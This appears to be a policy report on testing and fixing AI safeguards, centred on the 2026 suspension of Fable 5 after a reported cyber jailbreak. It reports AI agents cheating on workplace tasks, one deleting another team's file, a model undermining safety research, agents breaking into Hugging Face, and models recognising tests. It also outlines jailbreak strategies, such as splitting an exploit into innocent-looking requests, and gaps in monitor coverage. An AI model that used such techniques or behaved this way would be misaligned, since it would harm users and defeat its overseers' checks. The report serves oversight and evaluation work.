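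Fable 5 sends blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8. Its classifiers intervened throughout the cyber capability tests, so Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5 would perform almost identically to Opus 4.8 and give attackers no extra help. The system card does not report separate cyber capability scores for Fable 5.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported a more direct test in which Fable 5 was set to block requests instead of passing them on. The model made no progress on the cyber tasks. This is good evidence that the safeguards stop people who make such requests openly, but the test did not include attempts to evade the safeguards.

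For people who do try, the claim is only as strong as the red-teaming results. Suppose an attacker gets past the classifiers in 5% of attempts to write a Firefox exploit. Without safeguards, the underlying model succeeds 88.4% of the time and Opus 4.8 succeeds 8.8% of the time, so the attacker's overall success rate would be:

0.05 × 88.4% + 0.95 × 8.8% ≈ 12.8%

That is almost 50% more than Opus 4.8 alone would provide. A small failure rate matters because the stronger model is ten times as likely to succeed.

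The classifiers can take many turns to flag an attempt, and if Opus 4.8 then takes over work that Fable 5 has begun, the two together may do better than Opus 4.8 would alone. ExploitBench divides an attack into 16 steps, of which Opus 4.8 completed 5.56 on average and the unrestricted model 10.75. Running the test with this fallback on would show which score the combination is closer to. In the API, blocked requests fail by default instead of passing to Opus 4.8.

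The limit "no better than the fallback" also changes whenever Anthropic replaces the fallback model. After releasing Opus 5, Anthropic sent blocked biology requests to it instead of to Opus 4.8. Anthropic described Opus 5 as less capable in biology than Fable 5, but someone who triggers the classifier may still get more help than they would have in June.

### What weaker models could reproduce

In June 2026, a dispute over a reported jailbreak led Anthropic to test marginal risk in a single case. Amazon researchers had used the jailbreak to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to less capable models.

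Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many of the models tested, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic named eight: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.

This is strong evidence that the demonstration itself gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, which a refusal rate could not have shown. Three of the models came from other companies, so the result doesn't depend only on Anthropic's products.

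The result is weaker evidence about the jailbreak as a whole. Eight models reproduced one exploit, which shows that this exploit was easy, but another use of the same jailbreak might have produced something that none of the eight could match. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to its strongest models. To check this more thoroughly, testers could apply the jailbreak to tasks where the unrestricted model far outperforms Opus 4.8, such as the Firefox exploits. If Fable 5 still did no better than Opus 4.8, the jailbreak would have given access to little of the unrestricted model's extra skill.

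Reproducing a finding is also easier than making it. A model given the file that contains a flaw has a much simpler job than one searching a whole program. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify what information the weaker models received, how many attempts they needed or whether their safeguards were on. If GPT-5.5 needed a hundred attempts and Fable 5 needed one, both could produce the demonstration, but Fable 5 would still save an attacker time.

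Finally, Anthropic had a strong interest in the outcome, since the US government had restricted the model because of the report. The government's CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but that finding doesn't show whether weaker models could do the same work.

### Marginal risk

Microsoft made the much broader claim that releasing the Phi-3 models "does not have a meaningful impact on marginal risk" because larger, advanced models and other open information were already available.

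Under Clymer and colleagues' safety case, marginal risk is the expected harm per year with the release minus the expected harm per year without it. Microsoft measured neither, and it didn't specify which existing models it meant or which harms they could already cause. The existence of larger models is not enough to show that Phi-3-mini adds little risk, because developers can monitor and ban users of hosted models but not people who run Phi-3-mini on their own phones.

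The XSTest results support Microsoft's claim better than its own explanation does. Mistral 7B was also downloadable and refused only 4.0% of the unsafe prompts, so anyone who wanted a small, private model that would answer harmful questions already had one. Microsoft considered Phi-3-mini about as capable as Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5, so Phi-3 probably offered an attacker little that was new. The claim is therefore plausible, but it relies on general knowledge of the market and not on a test like Anthropic's, which checks whether existing models can do a specific harmful task.

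Even when measured accurately, marginal risk can also understate the risk that several models add together. Suppose ten companies release similar models, which together raise the chance of a serious attack from 1% to 5% a year. Withdrawing any one model would change almost nothing, because attackers would use the other nine. Each company can therefore truthfully claim that its own model adds almost no risk, but the ten estimates add up to far less than the actual increase of four percentage points.

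### Rules that refer to other models

Companies can follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. If a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model on a particular risk, the Code lets the developer do less work on that risk, for example by not bringing in independent outside evaluators. The developer must know the reference model well, and the new model must not score higher on relevant capability benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.

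There is a good case for this, because a developer may release several small updates or cheaper versions a year, and repeating every expert study for each would take specialists away from the models that are really new. Requiring developers to know the reference model well also prevents vague appeals to what is on the market. But "negligible" is used in place of a numerical statistical margin, so a developer could treat a small test that found no difference as proof of similarity.

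Other rules refer to rivals' releases. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found twelve companies with published policies for managing severe risks. An earlier edition noted that every policy METR studied used capability thresholds, which are meant to trigger stronger protections whatever competitors do. OpenAI's policy lets it adjust its requirements after a rival's release, but in April 2025 the company promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to acknowledge any adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

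Anthropic has compared Mythos 5 with other models on the market when assessing a risk that its safeguards don't fully cover. It thought that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's unrestricted biology skills, for example by stealing the model, but it didn't consider the risk of such access higher than for those other models. This may be true, but a thief would get more from Mythos 5 than from a weaker model. Anthropic also gave an absolute judgement, which is more useful. It considered the catastrophic risk from new chemical and biological weapons low, but higher than for any of its earlier models and very uncertain.

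The argument for such clauses is that if a rival already offers the same dangerous help, attackers can switch to the rival's model, so a developer that refuses to help may lose customers to a less careful company without preventing any attacks.

The main objection is that companies' standards can fall together. Suppose one company blocks 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a similar model that blocks 85%. The first company could lower its rate to 90% and still be more protective than its rival. A third company could then release a model that blocks 87% and point out that it isn't the worst. Each decision looks reasonable compared with the others, but the public is less safe than before. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards in one step, but it doesn't stop the rival from lowering its own further.

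This objection is strongest when the developer could still strengthen the weaker release, for example by adding classifiers to a hosted model. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so the comparison then describes a lasting change in what attackers can do.

### Common tests by outsiders

Developers choose which tests to run and which rival models to include, so tests that an outsider runs on everyone's models are a better basis for comparison. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, says that companies usually compare a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, which shows whether the safeguards improved but not whether they are good enough.

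FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into parts and wrote software that recombined the parts into a large range of attacks. It then ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under identical conditions. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. FAR.AI then estimated how much an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

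xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $58 to break across all the areas tested, and $24 for cyber alone. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These costs differ far too much to call the four models comparable.

The figures for the two strongest models apply only to FAR.AI's method. UK AISI, for example, had found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. FAR.AI warned that a skilled attacker would probably find many more weaknesses than its software did, and that a good result did not certify a model as secure.

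FAR.AI also published a minimum standard, which lists attacks that a frontier model should withstand. It includes only attacks that other developers already defend against in their products. The comparison is still with rivals, but with the better-defended ones, so one company's careless release doesn't lower the standard for the rest.

Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers, compared six models on cyber misuse in September 2026. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a set of 1,849 single-message prompts, all written by people, covering eight kinds of attack and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged the answers and counted one as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

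An open-weight model, which people can download, did worst, producing violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two were under 1%. With this many prompts, the margin of error is about two points, so chance can't explain these gaps. However, Oathout and colleagues don't name the models beside these headline rates, and each prompt was a single message. They recommend testing a model as a coding agent, since attackers use it that way.

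This limitation could change the models' ranking as well as their scores. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study by the networking company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) found that frontier models ranked differently when multi-turn attacks were counted alongside single-message attacks.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, is the broadest of these comparisons. It has reports on 78 models, and Gray Swan keeps the test questions private. The tracker measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons (54 models) and how often an agent cheats on ordinary work (20 models).

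| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the cheating test uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces and repeats each version five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file another team was using. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, while the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. On this test, a user could reasonably treat the two OpenAI models in the table as similar to each other, but not to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

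These misuse figures don't measure how many harmless requests a model refuses, which was the weakness in Phi-3-medium that the word "comparable" hid. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines refusals of harmful and harmless requests, giving more weight to the harmful ones. It also tests closed models through their developers' own services and open-weight models without any classifiers, which is how an attacker would probably use them.

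A combined score depends heavily on the weights. On XSTest, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of unsafe prompts and answered 73.6% of safe ones, while Llama-3 refused 81.5% and answered 97.6%. With equal weights, Llama-3 scores higher, at 89.6 to 85.1. If refusing unsafe prompts counts three times as much as answering safe ones, Phi-3-small scores higher, at 90.8 to 85.5. Scale Labs, Scale's research arm, avoids this in its FORTRESS benchmark by reporting risk and over-refusal separately, so readers can decide how much each matters.

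Most of these outsiders also have commercial ties to the industry they judge. Scale red-teams models for frontier developers. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises tests to the same companies, which can cite the findings in their model cards. Gray Swan's tracker also includes results for a version of an Nvidia model that carries the name of Gray Swan's product, Cygnet. Artificial Analysis worked with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make models, to develop the list of risks behind its index, and Scale and Gray Swan supported that work.

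Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which groups that assess the company's models should not own shares in it or depend on it financially. A testing company with many customers might meet that standard, but wanting to keep those customers could still affect which tests it publishes. Gray Swan published a harsh ranking of possible customers, which is some evidence against this. A comparison is also more credible when groups with different interests and methods agree. FAR.AI and Gray Swan tested different versions months apart, and both found OpenAI's models harder to jailbreak than Google's.

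## What happens when a flaw is found after release?

Outside experts keep finding new jailbreaks, so developers also need a process for dealing with those that appear after launch. Anthropic needed its process within days of releasing Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It shut the model off on 12 June because of a US government order and restored it on 1 July with changed safeguards.

### Fable 5's withdrawal and return

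The order followed the Amazon researchers' report that they had gotten Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and demonstrate an exploit for one of them. Amazon's cloud service offers Anthropic's models. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems* says Amazon reportedly took its findings to Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also spoke to US officials, though reportedly about frontier models in general.

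On Friday 12 June, officials telephoned Anthropic. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to the company, who said that on the first call officials gave no details and only asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. It was issued under export controls, which governments normally use to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

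On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations but kept the controls in place for everyone else, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

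### Was it a serious jailbreak?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the June order that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, foreign adversaries could too. Some of them told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the underlying model's full hacking abilities.

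A senior official also accused Anthropic of "recklessness" and said the company had not taken the request for a fix seriously enough. The source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything. Bove, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. These accounts are compatible, since a company can offer to fix a model and still refuse to withdraw it.

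In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and described it as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic complained that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. It also argued that withdrawing models for jailbreaks like this would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. That is probably true of a rule against any jailbreak, since UK AISI had jailbroken every system it tested. But the government never published the standard it was applying, so nobody can tell how many other models would have failed it.

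Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and has advised on international export controls, gave the best outside account of Amazon's report. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, she said the researchers gave three Claude models batches of open-source code with known flaws. Fable 5 refused at first, but the researchers used several manual steps to get it to produce scripts for testing whether a repair had worked. Defenders do this kind of testing every day, and Moussouris concluded, "It's not a jailbreak" (Ma, 2026).

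Dozens of security practitioners signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. AI Village, an AI security group, helped draft the letter. In *On Fable and Export Controls*, the group also called for a more transparent process. The signatories wrote that other commercial and open models could reproduce the findings. They also pointed out that the order did not cover OpenAI's Daybreak, which offered similar help finding and fixing flaws.

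Neither side's strongest claim is well supported. Nobody has published evidence for the officials' claim about six companies, which would be alarming if true, and the government lifted the controls after Anthropic had announced only one new classifier aimed at one technique. Moussouris could not rule the claim out, because she had seen only the research Anthropic gave her. On the other hand, Fable 5 refused the researchers' request until they worked around the refusal, which is a bypass in the ordinary sense. Anthropic itself used that word on 30 June, and it later listed exploit development among the activities Fable 5 is supposed to block.

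The disagreement was therefore about how much harm the output could do. The evidence on this favours Anthropic, because much weaker models reproduced the exploit demonstration. UK AISI's partial jailbreak, which Anthropic had disclosed at launch, looks more serious than anything publicly known from Amazon's report.

### The new classifier and who checked it

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says its safeguards now block the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. CyberScoop gave the figure as 99.9%, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't support that.

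The figure comes from what is essentially a regression test, and Anthropic does not say how many attempts it made or whether it tried variations on the technique. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how large that increase is, although it determines how much the fix inconveniences ordinary users.

Anthropic sets Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless but are close to dangerous ones, and calls this zone a "safety margin". A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers reaches material in the margin, not the material Anthropic is most worried about. Anthropic placed all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this category. But a wide margin also gives researchers more opportunities to show that the safeguards have failed, even when the failure unlocks nothing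 dangerous.

Several organisations checked parts of the case, but they published very different amounts of evidence.

| What needed checking | Who checked it | What they made public |
|---|---|---|
| Whether weaker models could do the same | Anthropic | The names of the models and a summary of the results |
| Whether the new classifier blocks the technique | Anthropic | The figure of over 99%, without details of the test |
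| How strong the old and new safeguards are | CAISI, the US government's testing centre | Nothing directly; Anthropic summarised its view |
| Whether the models might reach forbidden foreign users | The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security | The decision, without the analysis |

Anthropic says CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, but CAISI does not appear to have said so itself. In early December 2026, NIST's list of CAISI news included nothing on Fable 5's safeguards. NIST has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

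One possible reason is that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. On the day the government lifted the controls, a Republican senator asked it to let CAISI publish again, in a letter reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). But the instruction to stop can't be the whole explanation, because CAISI later published assessments of several Chinese models.

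Lutnick gave the nearest thing to a public verdict. He wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. In the post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he based the decision on an evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach forbidden users. Neither statement describes a test of the safeguards. It is hard to see why the government needed to withdraw the model if CAISI really found the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, and the public hasn't seen any reservations CAISI may have had.

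### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale after Fable 5 returned. It is an early draft that the company was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

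An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
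- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets full marks, while one that a trusted researcher has kept confidential can score zero.

If the capability gain is zero, the process ends at CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level. The assessor may raise this level, for example if nobody can fix the weakness soon or if an attacker could combine it with another, but may not lower it.

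Two invented cases show how the criteria work together.

| Criterion | A low-severity jailbreak | A critical jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Finds a flaw slightly faster than a free scanner would | Produces expert-level attacks that no available tool can match |
| Breadth | Works on one flaw | Works on many kinds of software and attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Takes a skilled user many attempts | Works on the first attempt |
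| Discoverability | A researcher found it after months and told only the developer | Someone has posted it on a public forum |

A developer could fix a less severe flaw at its normal pace. For the most severe class of flaw, such as a jailbreak that criminals are using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start introducing temporary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

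Amazon's technique would probably rate CJS-0, because weaker models could reproduce what the researchers got from it. That rating would have given the government a clear reason to leave Fable 5 available, but only if the government had accepted Anthropic's score for capability gain. So much depends on this criterion that a developer shouldn't be the only one to score it.

Adding the scores also hides some differences. A jailbreak with a capability gain of 4 and zeros elsewhere gets the same total as one that scores 1 on every criterion. The first might have helped a user find a critical, previously unknown flaw in software that millions of people use, while the second would be a minor nuisance. Anthropic lets assessors raise the level, which deals with this case but brings back the personal judgement that the scale was meant to reduce.

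A rating can fall as ordinary tools catch up, as in the Log4Shell example, or rise if a confidential technique leaks. A developer therefore has a strong reason to fix a broad jailbreak while only the person who reported it knows how it works.

### Faster reports and faster fixes

Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. These steps address a weakness in how the Amazon report reached the government, since a report sent through an established channel is more likely to arrive with its evidence. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which it admits harms its relations with customers.

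The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and a chance to test the fixes independently. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to measures that included proactively looking for security risks and dealing with them.

The government has no equivalent published procedure. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the June decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The law firm Spencer Fane noted that the letter lifting the controls set no criteria for reimposing them and provided no hearing or appeal. Another company that learns of a jailbreak in its model therefore can't predict whether the government will ask it to fix the model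 or withdraw it.

This uncertainty may discourage companies from reporting flaws. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might become less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with the government and might keep more models to themselves. Another think tank, CNAS (2026), proposed a standing process in which the government would collect jailbreak reports in one place, assess their severity and respond accordingly. It also wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were gaining ground. Having the government assess severity would help with the problem of developers rating their own jailbreaks, provided that the agencies had enough technical staff and published their reasoning.

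There is still a case for acting before the evidence is complete. If a jailbreak had given users access to all of Mythos 5's hacking capabilities, even a few days' delay could have allowed serious attacks, whereas customers can usually wait for a model to return. But the suspension also cut off people who were using the models to repair software, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could do the same work, stayed on sale. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, accepted that some export limits on AI might be justified but objected to the lack of clear rules and consistent standards.

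### Making safeguards less strict

Developers also have to correct safeguards that block too much. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. The alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while Anthropic made the classifier more precise. While the broad block was in place, people who asked about symptoms or laboratory results often got an answer from a less capable model.

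On 7 August Anthropic announced a new classifier that, in the company's tests, sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. To build it, the company rewrote the rules that define forbidden and permitted subjects, asked experts to comment on the changes, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Research in virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed off limits, so professional biologists gained much less than doctors and students.

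A relaxed classifier may let through something harmful that the old one caught. Anthropic checked that the new version would "generally" still block harmful and dual-use requests, but its announcement includes no miss rate and no results from people trying to get around it. The 85% figure is therefore good evidence that over-refusal fell, but little evidence on whether the protection stayed as strong.

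The relaxation came two months after launch, whereas Anthropic had tightened the cyber classifier in less than three weeks. The two projects differed in other ways, but the gap makes sense because a developer can quickly block a broad range of requests similar to a known jailbreak, while separating harmless requests from harmful ones takes many more examples and tests.

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, kept Fable 5's biology safeguards. Anthropic judged that the new model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It was somewhat uncertain about the second judgement.

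In cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic relaxed its rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the readable form of a program, which defenders usually have. It is still not allowed to do so in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from. When Gray Swan gave an automated attacker 24 code files with known flaws, the attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic's policy now permits this, although it seems very close to the behaviour that led to the withdrawal of Fable 5 less than three months earlier.

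Fable 5.1 wrongly triggers its safeguards less often than Fable 5 did at launch, but more often than Anthropic's Opus 5. It was about as robust as Fable 5 against Anthropic's own automated attacker. Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for any of the three models, but this does not rule out jailbreaks rated CJS-3 or below.

One outside test of Fable 5.1 revealed a problem that a classifier may be unable to fix. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking the model and never got it to produce a complete exploit by itself. But in ten sessions, the testers split an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational. In four of those sessions, they got a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the crucial steps. The testers never gave Fable 5.1 the whole plan. Anthropic's policy allowed each request, and blocking them would also have blocked ordinary security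 work. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help, though it doesn't present this as a test result. If they could, the method adds little risk.

### Models that nobody can recall

Fable 5 runs only on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, so Anthropic could withdraw the model within hours, and every user got the new classifier when it returned. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot do this. It can release a safer version later, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it.

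On 16 June, while Fable 5 was offline, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. If someone had found a dangerous jailbreak in that model the next day, neither Z.ai nor any government could have removed the weights from computers that had already downloaded them. Testing before release is therefore the last chance to prevent misuse of such a model with safeguards.

A developer may have only days to respond to a flaw before it publishes a model's weights. The Chinese company Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the British and American institutes jointly tested the model's hacking skills in that interval. According to TechInformed, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry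 out offensive operations. Moonshot then published the weights. Until then, it could have responded by adding a classifier or banning users, but those measures now affect only people who still use its own service.

The institutes compared Kimi K3 with American models whose safeguards they had turned off. The American models' results show what an attacker could do after a complete jailbreak, while Kimi K3's are much closer to what any user can do. Kimi K3's size provides some protection, because it has 2.8 trillion parameters, 200 times as many as Phi-3-medium, and so needs far more expensive hardware. But a criminal group could rent that hardware, or use a company that hosts the model with weak safeguards.

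Published weights also have the advantage that people with a copy can keep using a model after it is withdrawn. Security teams that relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight through no fault of their own, whereas a team with its own copy of a downloadable model could have kept working. This protects honest users when a withdrawal is a mistake, but it also lets attackers keep using a model that was withdrawn for good reason.

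Downloadable models also limit how long a fix to a hosted model matters. On 70 narrow hacking tasks, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months earlier, and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was about five months behind. In the institute's 2025 tests, the gap was six to ten months. UK AISI cautions that this doesn't predict how future models will compare, and narrow tasks are easier than complete attacks. But if the gap stays this small, safeguards on a hosted model may keep a hacking skill from most attackers for less than half a year. Defenders would need to repair the software that the skill puts at risk in that time.

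## How do outsiders judge the method?

The dispute over Fable 5 was hard to settle because few people outside Anthropic and the government could examine the evidence. Critics raise the same problem about the break-fix cycle in general. Most of them want developers to keep red-teaming but doubt the results deserve as much trust as companies and governments place in them.

### Is red-teaming "security theater"?

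In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked whether red-teaming had become security theatre, a measure that makes people feel safer without protecting them much. They examined recent exercises in the AI industry, surveyed the research literature and found that people used the term "red-teaming" for very different activities. The exercises differed in what the testers attacked, who they were, what resources they had and what happened to their findings. The purpose was often vague. A company could truthfully say it had red-teamed a model whether it had invited volunteers to chat with the model for an afternoon or paid specialists to attack it for months.

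Feffer and colleagues accepted that companies might be using the method well in private. They objected to people presenting it as an answer to every risk, which they thought came close to security theatre.

Developers have since become much more specific. The Astra system card states how much computing one search for jailbreaks used, what the outside teams could see and how OpenAI rated severity. OpenAI has also published guidance on what evaluators should report to support a claim that safeguards are robust: the behaviour they were testing for, the exact configuration of the safeguards, how they tried to produce the strongest attack, the software that carried it out, and the budget. OpenAI warns that a standard set-up is good for comparing systems but can make a model look less capable than it is.

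These details address much of the 2024 criticism about how tests work, but not the criticism about decisions, because developers still rarely disclose what result would stop a release.

Developers defend the method as a source of practical evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that outside assessments help confirm a company's safety claims and guard against blind spots. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this view, but the testers' findings support it. CAISI showed that two apparently useless flaws in ChatGPT Agent became dangerous when combined, and UK AISI found settings in OpenAI's products that let harmful material bypass moderation. A refusal rate would not have revealed either problem. The method is clearly more than theatre as a way to find faults, but that criticism is stronger when a developer uses red-teaming to show that few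 faults remain.

### Readers cannot check much of what developers report

System cards are the main public record of the cycle. In June 2026, while Fable 5 was offline, the Norwegian research centre Simula published a study of how far outsiders can rely on them. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The team judged the reporting and did not test the models.

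Outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on internal testing software or private methods, while others needed very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't select. Simula found similar practices across the industry. Together with what developers leave out about their rounds of testing, its findings suggest roughly this division:

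| Claim in a system card | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| How the public product responds to a request | Yes, within the developer's rules on use |
| A score on a public benchmark with ordinary settings | Usually, at some cost |
| A score from a private test, or one that needs a huge computing budget | Rarely without the developer's help |
| A result for a model without its safeguards | Only with special access |
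| How many rounds of fixes there were and what each one found | Only if the developer publishes the records |

The last three rows cover most of the evidence about the break-fix cycle. For example, Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks was measured on a version of the model without its classifiers, and the public cannot use that version. An outsider could try other prompts on the public product, but a different result would not show that OpenAI's figure was wrong.

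Simula also objected that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 disclosed poor results without drawing attention to them, under a reassuring headline. In tests by UK AISI, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research, meaning that it worked against attempts to test its behaviour. Mythos 5 and its safeguards were also worse at blocking prompt injection, and its handling of self-harm had declined. Simula considered the presentation of these results the clearest case of a model looking better than the evidence justified. It also noted that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 showed comparable declines.

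The three examples vary in strength. A sevenfold increase is large, but without the underlying rates, readers can't tell how often the behaviour occurs. The self-harm result is less clear because Anthropic's tests through the API were too small to distinguish Fable 5 from Opus 4.8. Anthropic's experts still judged the underlying model slightly weaker, so the criticism of the headline is still fair.

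Anthropic added a background security measure that reduces the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. Outside testers who don't know about it could conclude that the model lacks a skill that the measure is only suppressing.

Anthropic did better than its competitors by disclosing more about how its models compare with others and about contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the questions later used to test it. But it had stopped publishing some details about contamination.

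Developers have good reasons to keep jailbreaks and test questions private, and independent trackers partly make up for the secrecy. Simula's criticism also relied on unfavorable information that Anthropic had chosen to publish, so a careful reader can learn a lot from a system card. But the developer still decides which unfavorable information to include.

### Testing the final version comes too late

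OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was still developing its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as its main example of what outsiders miss if they see only the final version shortly before release. A misaligned model could do serious harm before a pre-release test, while only the company's staff are using it, for instance by running somewhere without oversight or by corrupting the training of its successor.

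Apollo also argues, citing METR, that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the misbehaviour in the activity it checks, but the company runs it on only 60% of internal use. If misbehaviour is equally common everywhere, the monitor catches 57% of it (0.95 × 0.60). A red team that tested only the monitor would report 95%, and would have to examine how the company uses the monitor to find the gap. Apollo's other reason for wanting earlier access is that a finished model may behave well because it recognises the test, which is known as evaluation awareness.

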